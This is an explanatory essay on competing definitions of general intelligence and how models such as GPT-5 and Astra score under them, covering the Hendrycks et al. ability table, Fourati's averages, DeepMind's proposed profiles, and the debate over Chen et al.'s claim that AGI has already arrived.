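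The formula also doesn't count what a model learned before the game began. Developers have known the format since March and could have trained models on thousands of similar games. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below the older model. Nobody has published such a comparison for Astra. People who have played video games also have relevant practice, though far less of it. The formula doesn't count thinking either. Astra's run, which scored 99.9 percent, cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

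The games are also much tidier than the world, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and nothing moves while the player thinks. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a messier test from November 2026, in which nine models controlled a simulated robot after five practice runs at each task. All nine steered it through a warehouse without moving the packages. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack. Some of the difficulty may come from the controls. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, and in all ten when software let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once.

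## How general intelligence is defined and how models score

Psychologists and AI researchers use the term "general intelligence" to mean at least three different things. Whether a model counts as generally intelligent if it can master an unfamiliar game but can hardly load a simulated dishwasher depends on the definition.

### A common factor, a range of abilities or a speed of learning

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every kind of mental test. Psychologists explain it with a common factor, $g$, that contributes to every score:

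$$\text{score}_j = \lambda_j\, g + s_j$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on the common factor, and $s_j$ is whatever affects only that test. With standardised scores, two tests with $\lambda$ values of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The factor describes how people differ, so nobody can calculate it for a single person or machine without a population to compare it with.

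People also call a system generally intelligent if it can do many kinds of task (breadth) and do them well enough (depth). A calculator, for example, has depth but lacks breadth because it only does calculations.

In 2019, in the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles, François Chollet objected that a developer can buy any amount of skill with enough training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some terms, his formula averages the following ratio over many tasks:

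$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising to the task}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

If two students start with the same knowledge and get the same mark, one after 10 hours of study and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent in this sense.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, rates differently under each definition of general intelligence. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a common factor in the test scores of 591 language models. GPT-5 would presumably rank high among those models, but this wouldn't show how it compares with people. On a test of breadth and depth, it scored 57 percent, where 100 represents a well-educated adult. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored about 10 percent on Chollet's ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a rough test of efficiency, and that its Pro version scored 18 percent.

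### Why a test for people may measure something else in a machine

A vocabulary test works as an intelligence test for people because most people hear many words, and some work out more of the meanings than others. A language model has read far more than any person, so its vocabulary score mostly reflects what was in its training text. Repeating a list of digits tests people's working memory, but a model can copy the list from its context window.

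Psychologists check a test by seeing whether its scores predict other things, such as school results. They have done these checks on people, and the results may not hold for a system that reaches its answers differently. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite a study in which models stayed accurate on medical tests even after researchers removed key information from the questions, so those scores weren't measuring the ability to diagnose.

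The common factor in models' scores may also have a different cause from the common factor in people's scores. Other studies have found that models' abilities improve together as the amount of computation used in pretraining increases. Larger models could therefore be better at almost everything without a single mental process producing all the scores.

### Ten abilities and a zero

The 57 percent score comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of correlations between test scores. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities under a smaller number of broad ones, with the common factor at the top. Hendrycks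 and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and scored each out of 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | Work out a hidden rule | 0 | 7 |
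| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number to it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Summarise a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses of a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
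| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and let people grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so two graders could reach different totals. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind, where the sample question is whether Mary knows about the mould in her Pringles. It would have scored lower with Gu and colleagues' harder questions about the same story.

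The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If storing memories counted twice as much as the other abilities, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 52 percent. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics each counted double, it would rise to 66 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

They also point out that a system could score 90 percent overall with a zero for storing new memories, which would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

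Fourati tries to build the penalty into the total by replacing the ordinary average of the $n$ scores $s_i$ with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. For a system that scores 90 and 10 on two abilities, the result is 50 at $p = 1$, 30 at $p = 0$ (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 18 at $p = -1$. Fourati averages the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. On a slightly different version of the scores, in which GPT-5's ordinary average is 58 percent, GPT-5 gets 24 percent and GPT-4 gets 7 percent.

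The new measure is too sensitive to zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent, but using a thousandth would give the same scores a mean of about 31 percent. If a new model matched GPT-5 except for scoring 30 percent instead of zero on storing memories, the ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 percent.

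Fourati justifies the penalty by noting that human abilities depend on each other. For example, poor working memory limits reasoning. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics despite a zero for storing new memories, so at least some of these dependencies don't hold for models. How much a zero should count depends on the use. Being unable to store new memories hardly matters for proving a theorem in one session, but matters a great deal for looking after a client for a year.

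### DeepMind's profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. It does not give a total score across the faculties.

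They criticise earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking good comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The tasks would be private, so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent party would check the results. For each faculty, the system's score would be the percentage of people it beats.

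A system above the human median on all ten faculties would be unlike a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to correlate, so the actual share must be higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind test what a system can do regardless of how it does it, so a high score would not be evidence for the same-mechanism claim. They test the whole system, including built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and because customers use the whole product. This suits the extended claim. Hendrycks and colleagues take a stricter view of long context windows and search tools, which they call "capability contortions" that hide a missing memory. A product that stores good notes could score well on memory under DeepMind's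 rules even if its underlying model would score zero under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules.

Testing whole systems makes some results hard to interpret. If a system looks up the date of a battle online, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that human participants should at least have the same tools.

Their paper contains profiles of three imaginary systems but no scores for real ones. The table from Hendrycks and colleagues stops at GPT-5, and at least one of its scores probably doesn't apply to the best models of 2026. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, but later models have done something very similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

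### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

Four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science argued in February 2026 that there is no need to wait for such scores. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, answer their own question with yes. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and ordinary people have enough of both.
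2. We attribute it to other people because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Current language models say and do things that would be more than enough evidence in a person.
4. It would be biased to demand more of a machine than of a person.
5. So we should conclude that these models have general intelligence.

For the third premise, Chen and colleagues describe levels of evidence. According to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, the lowest level is ordinary conversation of the kind Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The next level includes gold-medal results in mathematical olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached it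 too. They don't require the highest level, revolutionary scientific discoveries, because hardly any people make them.

They also answer a series of objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes several of these objections. The table adds a reply to each answer, and some of the replies come from philosophers who commented there.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Possible reply |
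|---|---|---|
| Models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio | Will Conner: what matters is adapting to feedback from an environment |
| They don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone asked | Conner: forming new goals in new situations may be part of generality |
| They need too much data | A chess master who took ten years is as good as one who took one | The slower learner will do worse at the next new game |
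| They make things up | People have false memories too | An expert often knows which of her answers are doubtful |
| They have no world model | A system needs only to answer "what if" questions | The answers also have to be consistent, and GPT-4's often weren't |

The reply about data seems the strongest. General intelligence includes dealing with tasks that nobody has prepared for, and on Chollet's definition, more efficient learners are more intelligent. How long someone took to learn chess doesn't matter, though, if we only want to know how well she plays.

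### Disputes about the definition

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence in new environments, not good results on a fixed set of tests. The term's history partly supports them. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, whose definition called for systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition in a 2007 book that popularized the term called for systems that could learn to solve problems unknown at the time the systems were built.

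But the term "AGI" has never had a single meaning. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that by some older definitions AI reached AGI several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks this happened with the first large language models, because they could do many things nobody had trained them to do. Gary Marcus, one of the three critics, also co-signed the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which rests on a list of tests, but those tests cover weaknesses as well as strengths.

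Chen and colleagues use a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They reply that objections about the body show a bias in favour of humans. The philosopher Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that the definition itself uses humans as the standard, and that controlling a body may be one of the tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) likewise complains that their article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The radio alien shows that a mind can be intelligent without moving, but not that such a mind could do almost everything people can.

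### Disputes about the inference

Judging from behaviour that something is intelligent is an inference to the best explanation. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* describes this as accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any available rival. Critics of Chen and colleagues say that the best explanation for a person's behaviour needn't be the best one for a machine's.

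The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave the example of an enormous table that lists a good answer to every possible question. The table would behave intelligently without being intelligent, so behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. But such a table isn't a serious rival explanation of a language model's behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible questions of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour. But size matters for an inference to the best explanation, because it compares only explanations that could be true.

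He argues more convincingly that when we judge people by their behaviour, we also know that they have brains like ours and no hidden access to the answers. Someone who knows that a shop sells wax fruit should look more closely at an apple there, and that isn't a bias against the shop. Similarly, it can be rational to ask for more evidence about a machine that has read most of the published tests, so the fourth premise fails as it stands.

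In *AI and the human mind*, published in the correspondence pages of *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that statistical token prediction is enough to explain what models do, so there is no reason to add intelligence. He argued that we have no such alternative explanation for people. His argument has the same weakness as the claim that a model is "just" a next-token predictor, since the training objective doesn't show what procedure the model learned. Oddly, his standard would also require us to stop calling people intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons.

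In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to treat humanlike text as evidence of thought, because engineers build language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. This is a good objection to the Turing test and to any other test that rewards sounding human. It is weaker for tasks where the output has to work. Salvaggio acknowledges that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

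Quattrociocchi and colleagues look for direct evidence that the procedures differ. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings were often the same. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently even if the material included warnings that the matter was uncertain. This is evidence against the claim that people and models use the same mechanism, but an overconfident system could still be generally intelligent.

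The same critics also question how well the models perform outside tests. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in ten years, and a report that only a minority of companies had earned much from it. These figures are weak evidence about intelligence because they also depend on prices, habits and regulation, and several of the studies predate the models in question. The critics' complaint that models need people to set tasks and check the results is more relevant. Chen and colleagues largely accept that models need people to set tasks, but deny that intelligence requires independence.

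Dellsén also discusses an objection by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that the best available explanation may still be false if nobody has thought of the true one. This objection may apply to both sides here. A model could have general methods for some kinds of problem and shortcuts for others, in which case neither "it is generally intelligent" nor "it only imitates" would be a good explanation of everything it does.

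### Perfect on the hard contest, worse on the easy one

Tenenbaum gives two examples of such a mixture. In December 2024, o1 scored as high as the top 0.1 percent of American school students on the AIME mathematics contest, but couldn't play tic-tac-toe properly. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders, aged about eight to ten.

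No person has a profile like that. Someone who can solve AIME problems can almost certainly solve math problems written for nine-year-olds, so teachers can infer the second ability from the first. People began to call such unevenness "jagged" after Andrej Karpathy used the word in July 2024, when leading models still gave wrong answers when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger.

Tenenbaum doesn't name the children's contest, so the result is hard to interpret. Contests for that age often rely on pictures, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave the earlier GPT-5 no points for visual reasoning. If GPT-5.2 failed because it misread drawings, the result shows a weakness in vision rather than in elementary mathematics. In either case, how hard people find a problem is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it.

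Chen and colleagues can reply that people are uneven too, since nobody masters every field. But a chemist who knows no law is aware of that and can usually study some. A model's unexpected failure on an easy task is different, because both the model and its user may fail to predict it. A high score in one area therefore supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a person, though the model may still have general intelligence in some sense.

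### What researchers expected from scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey question did not define "AGI" or "current approaches". Respondents who doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI were doubting the text-only claim if they had larger base models in mind, or the extended claim if they included reinforcement learning and tools. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the survey came out. Because the question asked whether scaling would be enough, a respondent could have doubted that and still expected AGI within a few years from some new idea.

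Since then, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 has risen from 3 percent to more than 90, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen from almost zero to most of the available points. Any prediction that progress on such tests would stall was therefore wrong. But the improvement doesn't show that the majority was mistaken about scaling alone, because much of it came from reinforcement learning and better handling of long records.

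Musser reports that OpenAI presented its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 as a sign that AGI had arrived or was close. Researchers who had worked on AGI long before it became popular weren't persuaded. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, which is Chollet's standard. Ben Goertzel had used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If the standard for AGI is a well-educated adult, doing what Goertzel can do, but faster, comes close to meeting it.
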